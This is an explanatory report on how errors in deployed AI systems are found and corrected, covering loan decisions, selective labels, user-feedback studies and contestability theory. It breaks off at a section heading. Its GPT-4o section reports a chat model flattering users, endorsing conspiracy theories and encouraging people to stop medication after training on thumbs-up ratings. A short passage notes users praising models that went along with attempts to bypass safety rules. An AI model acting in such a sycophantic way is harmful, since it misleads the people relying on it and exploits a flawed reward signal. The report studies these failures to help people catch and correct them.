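# Explainability and the detection and correction of errors in deployed AI systems

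## How errors in deployed systems come to light, and where opacity gets in the way

Banks, insurers and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or to help staff decide, whether to grant a loan, pay a claim or leave a post online. Most of these systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that engineers fit to records of past cases and that turns the facts of a new case into a score or a label. Errors come from models and from the people and databases around them. Explainability is the degree to which people can get an account of why a system gave a particular output. The word also names the research field that develops ways of producing such accounts, where researchers have long promised that explanations will help people find and correct errors.

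In this report, the decision subject is the person the system decides about, and the operator is the organisation that runs the system and can change it. An explanation is any account, accurate or not, of why a system gave an output. A system is opaque when the people who run it or receive its outputs cannot tell what produced those outputs. Opacity hinders correction because a wrong output, such as a mistaken refusal letter, seldom looks different from a correct one.

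### From a wrong output to a corrected system

Correcting an error takes five steps. Someone notices that an output is wrong, someone reports it to a party able to act, someone diagnoses the cause, someone repairs it, and someone checks whether the same cause has led to errors in other cases. The steps can overlap or change order, and the process can stop at any of them.

The person affected by a decision or an employee who reviews outputs is usually the one who notices an error. Either needs to see the output and compare it with the facts of the case or with how the system treated similar cases. People outside the organisation running the system often have that knowledge when its engineers do not. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected cases in which ordinary users found faults that internal testing had missed. Twitter users showed that the service's image-cropping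 algorithm favoured white faces over Black ones, although the company said it had tested for bias beforehand. Another team spent many months working on gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Those users could see one another's results and try again with another picture, but a refused loan applicant sees only the decision about her. Court records give little idea of how many people are stopped at this point. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) sorted 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions by the main obstacle to the challenge. The lack of any reason for the decision was the main obstacle in only 7 percent. But as Stewart acknowledges, people who never learn why they lost out may never sue, so the figure applies only to cases that were litigated.

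A report of an error needs to reach someone who can act on it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) distinguish reports that go to the operator, to an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital collecting complaints about note-taking software) and to an outside body such as a government agency or a charity. Sometimes public complaints are enough without a formal channel. When OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, users complained on social media that it now endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and the company withdrew the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was widespread and produced striking posts. Complaints about a less dramatic fault that affects a small group are unlikely to spread in the same way.

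At the diagnosis step, different people hold the relevant knowledge. The decision subject knows the facts of her own life but not what the operator's database holds about her, while the engineers can read the database but do not know which entries are false. The engineers also need a record of the inputs, the model version and the rules in force on the day of the decision. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language software, describes a similar division between a model's developers and the people who give feedback on it. Engineers who build a classifier for medical records, for example, may have to ask doctors whether its reasons make medical sense.

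Correcting an error can mean reversing one decision or removing the cause. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reserve "debugging" for work that both finds the cause and fixes or mitigates it. Stewart considers finding an error without fixing it a failure in its own right, and gives the example of a credit bureau that acknowledges an error but does not correct the record.

As Dai and colleagues note, one person's bad experience does not necessarily imply a problem with the whole system. It may come from an isolated mistake, such as a clerk's typing error, or from a systematic error, which recurs for a definable kind of case. The person affected can rarely tell which. Checking for other cases requires access to many files and a description of the fault precise enough to search for.

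### Three sources of opacity

The usual account of why people cannot see into these systems comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 separated three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. Operators may hide how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop fraudsters from gaming the rules. Most people could not read the code even if they had it. Even specialists with full access cannot trace how a complex model reaches an output, because it combines so many inputs in so many ways. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, worked with 2,409 recorded features for each loan application. The parameters of their type of model cannot be inspected directly, so they fitted a simpler model to its predictions to see roughly how it treated applicants.

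A duller obstacle can be just as effective. If nobody stored the inputs, nobody can reconstruct the decision, however simple the model.

These obstacles affect different people. Secrecy keeps the person a decision is about from noticing an error, but it doesn't hinder the operator's engineers. Complexity does hinder the engineers, mostly when they are diagnosing an error. Publishing the source code would end one kind of secrecy but would hardly help someone who was refused a loan.

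### Where an error can lie

An error can lie in the input data, in the learned model, in the threshold or rule that turns a score into a decision, or in how people use the output. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use a notation that separates data, model and threshold. For a loan application, x stands for the true facts about the applicant and x̃ for the facts in the lender's files. The true probability that a person with facts x repays is p(x), the model's estimate of that probability is p̂, and the threshold is τ. By its own standards the lender should approve the loan when p(x) > τ, but it actually approves when p̂(x̃) > τ.

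A deployed system can make errors because its input data are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues mention duplicate entries in a credit history and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. A system can also make errors because the relationship its model learned between inputs and outcomes differs from the real one. A common cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe models that sorted messages by topic using punctuation marks, because the people who wrote about one topic happened to punctuate in their own way.

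The same threshold τ appears on both sides of the comparison because Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as the lender's choice about how much risk to accept. People can dispute that choice, and a threshold can also be simply wrong, as when someone enters 0.8 instead of 0.6. The notation does not cover errors of use. For example, an insurer might build a score to select claims for closer review, and busy staff might start to treat a high score as grounds for refusal. Those refusals are wrong even if the data, model and threshold are all correct.

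Even with perfect data and a perfect model, a lender would refuse some people who would have repaid, because the model can give only a probability of repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal epistemically correct, since the recorded facts supported it, but normatively incorrect, since the lender's aim is to lend to people who repay. Engineers will find no fault behind it, but a further fact about the person that was not among the system's inputs could change the decision.

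### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. LIME, a widely used method, feeds the model many altered versions of a case, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. With a text classifier, each word gets a score.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, for example that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $2,500 a month. Software finds one by searching for a case that closely resembles the real one but gets the opposite decision. Much of the interest in counterfactuals concerns recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better one next time. People who suspect the decision was wrong need contestability,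 the ability to show the error and have the decision reversed.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how each input affects the output. One example is a scorecard that adds and subtracts points for income, debts and missed payments. For a model that nobody can read this way, software can compute an explanation afterward, called a post-hoc explanation. Most feature attributions and counterfactuals are of this kind. Post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the model, so researchers test the methods that produce them. Even an accurate explanation of how a model gets from inputs to output doesn't show whether the inputs were true.

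### An invented example: weekly pay recorded as monthly pay

Suppose a lender receives income data automatically from payroll companies. For some workers the data gives weekly pay, but the lender's software records it as monthly pay. The software therefore records an applicant who earns $1,000 a week, or about $4,333 a month, as earning $1,000 a month. The lender requires $2,500 a month, so it refuses her.

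If the letter contains only the refusal, she has nothing to check. Her debts, a late payment or a short credit history might each explain it. She will probably apply elsewhere or give up.

Suppose the letter now gives the reason "insufficient income", much as US law requires a lender to state its principal reasons. The reason is accurate in that her income did decide the outcome. She knows her income but not the lender's requirement, and a requirement above $4,333 is plausible for a large loan. She therefore reasonably tries to borrow less or earn more, even though the fault is in the lender's software.

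An applicant who is shown "income recorded: $1,000 a month" needs no knowledge of models to spot the error. She can check a payslip, recognise the figure as her weekly pay, and report both the error and its likely cause. Only this version of the explanation exposes the error. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that errors in the data often stay invisible to applicants, who typically know only the details they entered themselves.

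A feature attribution would help her no more than "insufficient income" did, since a genuinely low income would produce the same large negative score. A counterfactual that included a figure would be more useful. If she read that $2,500 a month would have been enough, she would realise that she already earns more, though she still wouldn't know what had gone wrong. The figure helps because she can compare it with her own income.

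Her payslip lets a clerk correct her file, but if the clerk just overwrites the figure and closes the case, the next applicant on weekly pay will be refused in the same way. If an engineer traces the figure back to the feed, the lender can then search for every applicant whose weekly pay came through it.

### Selective labels

The lender in the example might never have found the fault on its own. It checks its model by comparing predictions with repayments, but it sees repayments only on the loans it made, so it can't tell which refused applicants would have repaid. At most, it would have slight evidence of the fault, because the few weekly earners who earned enough to be approved anyway would repay more reliably than their recorded incomes suggested.

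Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, hiring, lending and content moderation among the fields where researchers have found the same problem.

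Lenders discover wrongful approvals when they lose money on them, but wrongful refusals, which harm the applicant, stay hidden because a refused loan leaves no repayment record. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans, using its loan officers' past decisions as test data. The repayment record showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan the model would have refused, but there was no record to check when they had refused a loan the model would have approved.

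D'Amour, explaining a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows how much uncertainty this leaves. In this calculation, a wrongful approval counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as ℓ units. When the model would approve an applicant the officers refused, it does one unit worse than the officers if that person would default, and ℓ units better if that person would repay. Nobody knows which would happen, so the range of possible differences in average harm between the model and the officers has a width of (1 + ℓ) times the share of such applicants. If they make up a tenth of all applicants and both errors count equally, the model could make up to ten more or ten fewer errors per hundred applicants than the officers on these cases alone.

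Retraining on the same records can entrench the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every accepted applicant turns out well. Retraining on only those applicants pushes the model's single parameter to its highest permitted value, regardless of how the rejected applicants would have turned out.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, examined how a lender's test results change when models are tested only on applicants who received loans. They took 7,414 personal loan applications from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9 percent of them, and used patterns in the real data to simulate funding decisions and defaults for all applicants. They then tested a range of models on all applicants and on funded applicants only. For every model,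 the funded-only test understated the gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. It also overstated the accuracy of some models. The researchers assumed that refused applicants behave like funded ones with the same recorded details, so the simulation cannot capture anything the bank's staff knew but did not record.

Kozodoi and colleagues had stronger evidence because their lender, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 percent went bad, compared with 39 percent of those it approved in the usual way. Estimates of the model's ranking accuracy based only on accepted applicants were typically off by about 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A method that filled in probable outcomes for rejected applicants reduced the error to about 0.01.

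The random sample can also be used to make a rough estimate of wrongful refusals. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If 66 percent of all applicants and 39 percent of accepted ones go bad, then 16 to 27 percent of those refused would have repaid. This estimate is valid only if both samples came from the same pool of applicants. It also can't be used to distinguish people refused because of a faulty record or model from people whose true circumstances made them look risky.

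This knowledge is expensive to get because the lender has to make loans of which two-thirds go bad, and Kozodoi and colleagues could cite only one earlier line of research with similar data. A lender that runs no such experiment relies largely on rejected applicants to point out its mistakes.

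## How explanations change the feedback users give

A report of a mistake helps an operator only as far as it points to a cause. Most software lets users press a thumbs-down button or type a short complaint, and either one marks an output as bad without indicating why. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, whose email program sorts her messages into folders. She wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to "sports" if they mention hockey and to "project" if they concern the group's work. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to "sports", the move doesn't show whether her reason was the topic or the sender, and the program may start filing all of Bob's mail there. If the program showed her which words it had based its choice on, she could remove Bob's name and add "hockey".

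Users of chat assistants often give very little usable feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 percent contained feedback, some of it as short as "wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations closely and found far more, with feedback in over half of users' messages late in long conversations. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as feedback, and many of their conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had already marked as containing feedback. But a language model prompted to detect feedback caught only 36 percent of what they had marked by hand, so automatic counts over large collections probably miss much of it.

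### Correcting the classifier's reasons

Kulesza and colleagues built a small email program, EluciDebug, to test an approach they call explanatory debugging. The program shows the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects the reasons. Its classifier is a naive Bayes model. For each folder c, the model takes the share of training messages that belong to c and multiplies it by the probability of finding each word of the new message in that folder. The folder with the highest result wins. The word probabilities come from counts:

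Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times word w occurs in the training messages for folder c. The constant p, usually 1, keeps the probability above zero for words that never occur there. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses.

When a user opens a message, the program shows the words that led to its prediction, with larger type for words that favour one folder more strongly, and a chart of how many messages each folder holds. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. The user can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. Dragging a bar up raises p, a number added to the count of times the word occurs in that folder. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, each with a p of 1, and they occur 190 times in the hockey messages, including three occurrences of "ice". The probability of "ice" is then (1 + 3) / (10 + 190), or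 2 percent. If the user raises its p to 7, the probability becomes 10 / 206, or nearly 5 percent. The program then updates its predictions, highlights the ones that changed, and lets the user undo the adjustment.

To test EluciDebug, the researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separated messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label any of 1,185 more. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, where they could only put messages in the right folder.

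Afterwards, participants had to explain why a similar classifier would file certain short messages the way it did. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52 percent higher than the control group's 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to the topic, which the control group tended to overlook. The test may have widened the gap, because only the EluciDebug group could consult a word panel while answering.

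On average, each action by an EluciDebug user also improved the system's accuracy about twice as much as an action by a control user. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The average gain per action was 0.0034 in the EluciDebug group and 0.0016 in the control group, and the final scores were 0.85 and 0.77, respectively.

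The control group did better in one comparison, however. EluciDebug's classifier started with only ten words, but when the researchers let the classifiers use every word in the labelled messages, the control group's average score was 0.94 and the EluciDebug group's was 0.87. The control group had labelled almost four times as many messages, 182 per person against 47. When labels are reliable and quick to give, as they are for sorting hockey messages from baseball messages, many corrections without reasons can improve a classifier more than fewer corrections with reasons.

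Explanatory debugging is also unusually easy with naive Bayes, because the list of words serves as both the explanation and the controls. A large neural network has no single number for "ice" that a user could adjust, so engineers have to turn the correction into new training data or a change to the training process. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment in which crowd workers looked at LIME explanations for ten predictions and picked out words that should not have mattered. The experimenters deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model, which generalised better after each of three rounds. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) describes a similar approach for images, in which a user can instruct a model to ignore part of a scan. But only two of the 15 studies of language software that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed in 2021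 worked with pre-trained language models, which now dominate the field.

### Faults that users can see but cannot fix

EluciDebug gave people explanations and a richer way to respond at the same time, so its results cannot distinguish the effects of the two. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied them independently in two online experiments with 180 people each, again using hockey and baseball messages. Half the participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the label, and a third could name three words that should count. The classifier was right about 76 percent of the time in the first experiment and about 94 percent in the second.

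With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to trust or use it. The chance to give feedback had the opposite effect, so the worst combination was an explanation with no way to give feedback. The two effects seem to have been additive, since the experiment found no significant evidence that explanations were more frustrating for people who could not give feedback. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the classifier's poor quality. With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback changed frustration, but people trusted it less when they were asked to name words without seeing an explanation than when they were offered neither feedback nor an explanation.

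After the first experiment, the researchers applied each participant's feedback to the weaker classifier. Corrected labels raised its accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and words that participants suggested as reasons raised it by 9.7. Showing participants the classifier's own reasons changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

That result is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because participants could suggest good words but could not remove bad ones, and seeing the classifier's reasons should help most with removal. EluciDebug users removed an average of 7.4 of the ten words their classifier started with, and they needed to see the list to remove them.

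Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that many people expect software to learn from mistakes that nobody has reported. Among participants who could not give feedback to the weaker classifier, 53 percent thought it would now correctly classify a message it had earlier misclassified. People who believe this have less reason to report errors.

Giving feedback does not always improve people's opinion of a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) found that people who corrected the boxes that software had drawn around objects in photos trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Adjusting the words that identified a text's topic had no such effect. The researchers think the results differed because a box is either right or wrong, while the choice of words is partly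 a matter of opinion. Participants thought the image system was getting worse and the text system better, although the accuracy of both stayed the same. Users' impressions may therefore be unreliable evidence that a system's accuracy is changing.

### What users of a bird-identification app wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They showed them three real identifications, two of them wrong, with mock-up explanations. One kind was a heatmap over the important parts of the photo, and another matched parts of the bird to similar parts in training photos.

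Fourteen of the 20 participants wanted explanations so that they could learn to identify birds themselves, and seven wanted help deciding when to trust the app. Four hoped to give it better inputs, including one who wanted to know what to change about a photo so that the app would get it right. Users of the app can make this kind of correction by taking another picture, whereas a refused borrower usually has to reapply or appeal. Several participants complained that the heatmaps just highlighted the whole bird, and some said this didn't show them how to take a better photo.

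Three participants wanted to use explanations to send corrections to the developers. One imagined tapping a region where the app had mistaken part of a tree for part of the bird. This would show developers that the background was the problem, which a thumbs-down could not do. All three used, studied or worked with AI in their daily lives, so the wish may be less common among other users. The interviews also recorded only what people said they would do.

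Birdwatchers often use the Merlin app because they don't know what they are looking at, which makes its mistakes hard for them to spot. One participant worried that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would mislead people who were trying to learn. Another pointed out that if the app relied on users to check its data, their mistakes could end up in later versions.

### Helping users of chat assistants say what is wrong

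Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about chat assistants. Several could see that a reply was wrong but struggled to explain why. Many just repeated the request, started a new conversation or finished the task themselves. Most of the five inexperienced users did not know that they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a ChatGPT-style interface that makes feedback easier to give. Users can attach comments to particular passages, compare two versions of a reply, and get help turning a vague complaint into a specific one. They can also press an explanation button to get the model's account of which context and instructions it used. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and one with ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. The comparison tested all the features together, so it doesn't show how much the explanation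 button contributed. The model's account of its own reasoning may also be inaccurate.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Ratings given without reasons can contribute to a fault, as they did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

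ChatGPT's models are trained partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI regards these ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

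OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so this one had some of the same bias as the new reward signal. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI launched the update based on the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

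The update reached all users by Friday, 25 April. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thanked the users who had spoken up, but it is unclear from either account how much their complaints counted compared with the company's own data.

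A thumbs-up for flattery looks the same in the training data as a thumbs-up for a correct answer. Collecting more ratings would not have solved this, because if users consistently favour agreement, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that preference. The written complaints were more useful because they described the fault. Users could write them without an explanation of the model because the flattery was visible in the replies. The episode therefore supports asking users to give reasons for their feedback more than it supports showing them explanations of the model.

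### When corrections make a model worse

Even a well-reasoned correction can do harm. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn of "local decision pitfalls", where fixes to individual predictions add up to worse performance overall. *Orbit* (2024) attributes this to users generalising too far from a single case. An EluciDebug user might see a hockey message filed under baseball because it contains "player", and drag that word towards hockey. That fixes the message, but the classifier may then misfile baseball messages it had been getting right. People also tend to correct the few reasons that surprise them most and ignore the rest. People without technical training are poor at judging how much weight a reason should have.

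Some users want things the operator does not. Liu and colleagues found people praising chat models for going along with attempts to bypass their safety rules, so training on praise alone can reward the wrong behaviour. Users also complain about justified refusals. *WildReward* (2026), which drew about 186,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, corrected around 572 such cases and discarded messages whose meaning was unclear.

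Training with detailed complaints can also make a model worse. Liu and colleagues took replies that users had criticised and had a stronger model rewrite them, using either the criticism or the original request alone. They then trained smaller models on the rewritten replies. Vicuna-7b did best on a test of short questions when the rewrites used the criticism. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, those rewrites lowered its score from 26.0 to 24.5 or 23.4, depending on the source of the conversations, while rewrites made without the criticism raised it to about 28 in both cases. Mistral-7B improved on WildBench either way, but less when the rewrites used the criticism. One explanation the researchers suggest is that complaints often contain wishes the original request left out. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

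EluciDebug deals with bad corrections by showing their effects immediately and letting the user undo them. That works for a personal email program, where a bad correction affects the person who made it. In a shared model, one person's correction changes the results for everyone else. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend using feedback from many people and letting them check and revise it before the operator updates the model.

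## What an explanation lets a person prove about a wrong decision

The user of an email program can correct its classifier directly, but a refused loan applicant has to persuade the lender. For recourse, an explanation only has to name something she can change, such as a debt to pay off, but to contest the refusal she needs evidence of a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse assumes the lender and applicant are cooperating, whereas a lender facing a challenge may prefer that she never finds the error.

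Recourse and contestation often require different facts. Learning that the lender would have approved her if she were white or thirty years younger doesn't help an applicant seeking recourse, because she can't change her race or age. The same fact would be very valuable if she were contesting the refusal. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot serve both purposes.

### What makes a decision wrong

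Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standards. As before, x and x̃ are the true and recorded facts, p and p̂ the true and estimated probabilities of repayment, and τ the lender's threshold. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, they define three decisions:

- the normatively correct decision, d* = y
- the epistemically correct decision, d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0
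- the actual decision, d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise 0

A decision is normatively contestable when d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, for example when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable when d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x), meaning that the lender's decision differed from the one the true facts warranted at its chosen level of risk.

Two weaker levels concern the applicant's neighbourhood, meaning all possible cases within a small distance ε of hers. Her decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model gives the wrong decision in at least one of those cases. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if it gives the wrong probability for at least one of them, which may not affect any decision. For example, if the threshold is 0.80, an estimate of 0.90 leads to the same decision as the correct probability of 0.85. Most models are inaccurate somewhere, so showing this gives a lender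 little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues chose the lender's own standards because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender cannot easily dismiss an argument based on its own rules. They deliberately leave out ethical objections to those rules.

### Why the error may lie in someone else's case

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan cases, to show what explanations can and cannot establish. The model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. According to the counterfactual explanation, it would have approved a request for 1,382 marks.

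Refusing a loan but approving a larger one looks absurd, since a larger loan is harder to repay. If the applicant is right that asking for more should never help, the model made a mistake about one of the two loans. But the mistake could be approving the larger one, and the lender can reply that it should have refused both. The model was also poor, a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to overfit. It was right in about 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. A lender's model would probably produce fewer such results.

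One of their counterexamples, slightly adapted, shows how a sound intuition can mislead. Suppose each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1 that equals the true probability of repayment, and the approval threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve everyone above it. Its model, however, estimates the probability as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant with a score of 0.20 learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26. She rightly thinks that such similar people should get the same decision. But the model was correct to refuse her, and its error is the approval at 0.26.

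The same model shows the limits of LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near one case. Around a score of 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the score rises, so LIME gives the score a negative coefficient even though a higher score ought to help. The estimates there are wrong, since the model gives 0.80 where the true value is 0.60. But both numbers are above the threshold, and every decision for scores within 0.1 of this applicant's is correct. Even concluding that the estimates are wrong requires LIME's formula to fit the model closely, because if the fit is poor, the negative sign may come from LIME.

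Freiesleben and colleagues also consider Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes in nearby cases. An anchor might be "loans over 31 months to people with this type of checking account", all of which the model refuses. An applicant might respond that good savings are reason enough to approve a long loan. If her rule is valid, the model is wrong in cases that meet the conditions of both rules, but her own case may not be one of them, as in their counterexample. If it is, she has a stronger case than their theorem suggests, because her savings and her rule prove the refusal wrong without the anchor. Few such rules are safe, however, because other facts can outweigh them, as an applicant's debts can outweigh a high salary.

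### One applicant and three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence warrant reversing a decision: false information in the file, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts the model didn't use. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.80, and its model gives an applicant 0.71.

The applicant asks for her file and finds a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Without that debt, the model's estimate is 0.78, which is still too low for approval, so the lender should correct the record but the refusal stands. If the estimate had risen to 0.82, her challenge to the refusal would have succeeded, because a lender that trusts its model cannot consistently refuse someone the model would approve on the true facts. To make this argument, she needs to see the recorded facts and run the model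 on corrected ones, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

At 0.78 she is close to the threshold, where the choice of model matters. Engineers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the seed for its random steps. Different choices can produce models that are equally good overall but disagree about individuals, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 38 would approve her while 62 would refuse. If approval is correct, 62 models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 38 are wrong. Either way, a model produced by this procedure had at least a 38 percent chance of being wrong about her:

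P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

Disagreement among the models is weaker evidence of a wrong decision than a false record. The bound is the smaller of two shares, so it is never more than half and can't by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is also the same whichever way the majority decides. If 97 of the 100 models would refuse her, the bound is 3 percent, and it is still 3 percent if 97 would approve her and the lender happened to use one of the other three. If all the models agree, the bound is zero, although models trained on the same records may share the same mistake. Disagreement is a good reason for someone to review the case, but hardly enough to reverse the decision automatically. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how far the models disagree about them, and to draw the models at random without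 regard to the applicant. Otherwise a lender could pick models that support its decision.

Finally, suppose she has just signed a permanent employment contract, which the model has no input for. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence when it changes the correct decision. If e is the contract, it changes the decision when P(y = 1 | x) is at most 0.80 but P(y = 1 | x, e) is above 0.80. For example, if 86 percent of people with her record and such a contract repay, the lender should approve her. The lender probably doesn't have this statistic because its model never used contracts, so she has to argue that the contract makes her likely enough to repay, and the two sides have to negotiate.

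Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of challenge with a theorem that an ideal model with more evidence never makes more wrong decisions on average. If every error counts equally, that holds in general only for a decision threshold of 0.5. Suppose 85 of every 100 applicants repay, and a lender approves anyone whose probability of repaying is at least 0.80. The lender approves them all and makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then splits the applicants into two groups of 50, with repayment rates of 95 and 75 percent. The lender now refuses everyone in the weaker group and makes 40 mistakes on average, nearly all of them wrongful refusals. It still does better by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.80 implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as a wrongful refusal. Applicants who choose which evidence to submit face less risk of being wrongly refused because of it, since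 they can leave out whatever would hurt them.

The applicant should check her file first, because the calculation about disagreeing models assumes that the file is correct. If the file includes someone else's debt, the results from the 100 models are worthless.

European law may already entitle people to such evidence. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing and to express their point of view. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this includes submitting further evidence, and that a right to an explanation could include what-if access and information about disagreeing models. They acknowledge that lenders may object to the cost and to exposing trade secrets.

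### The case for explanations

An applicant has to suspect an error before she can prove one, and much of the case for explanations concerns this earlier stage. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who popularized counterfactual explanations in 2017, argued that they help people contest decisions by revealing the "external factors and key variables" behind them. Huang and Grote, who quote the passage, add that counterfactuals take little computation, require no access to the model's internals and make sense to people without training.

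Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can use explanations to challenge a decision when they combine them with their own intuitions. A person who learns how a model treats loan size can recognise that this treatment makes no sense, which the engineers may have missed. In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh based a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", and the ability to contest decisions is central to this idea. She suggests that case workers could help people advocate for themselves.

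One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who failed to get low-skill service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. To argue that the tests had kept him from getting the jobs, he needed to know a counterfactual, that a better score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness caused the low score and was largely irrelevant to the work, which he could not do with any counterfactual.

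In some discrimination cases, the counterfactual alone may prove that the decision was wrong. If an employer would have interviewed an applicant had she been white, with everything else the same, the employer has wronged her even if its prediction about her work was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument does not apply to such cases because it concerns only errors of prediction.

The two papers also set different standards of proof. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only for enough to trigger a review. The applicant who could have borrowed 1,382 marks but not 1,344 would easily meet the lower standard. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller also think a person needs an explanation to contest a decision, but they doubt that a counterfactual would be enough in court. They leave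 open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to challenge a decision is also enough for the review that follows.

### Which counterfactual the person gets

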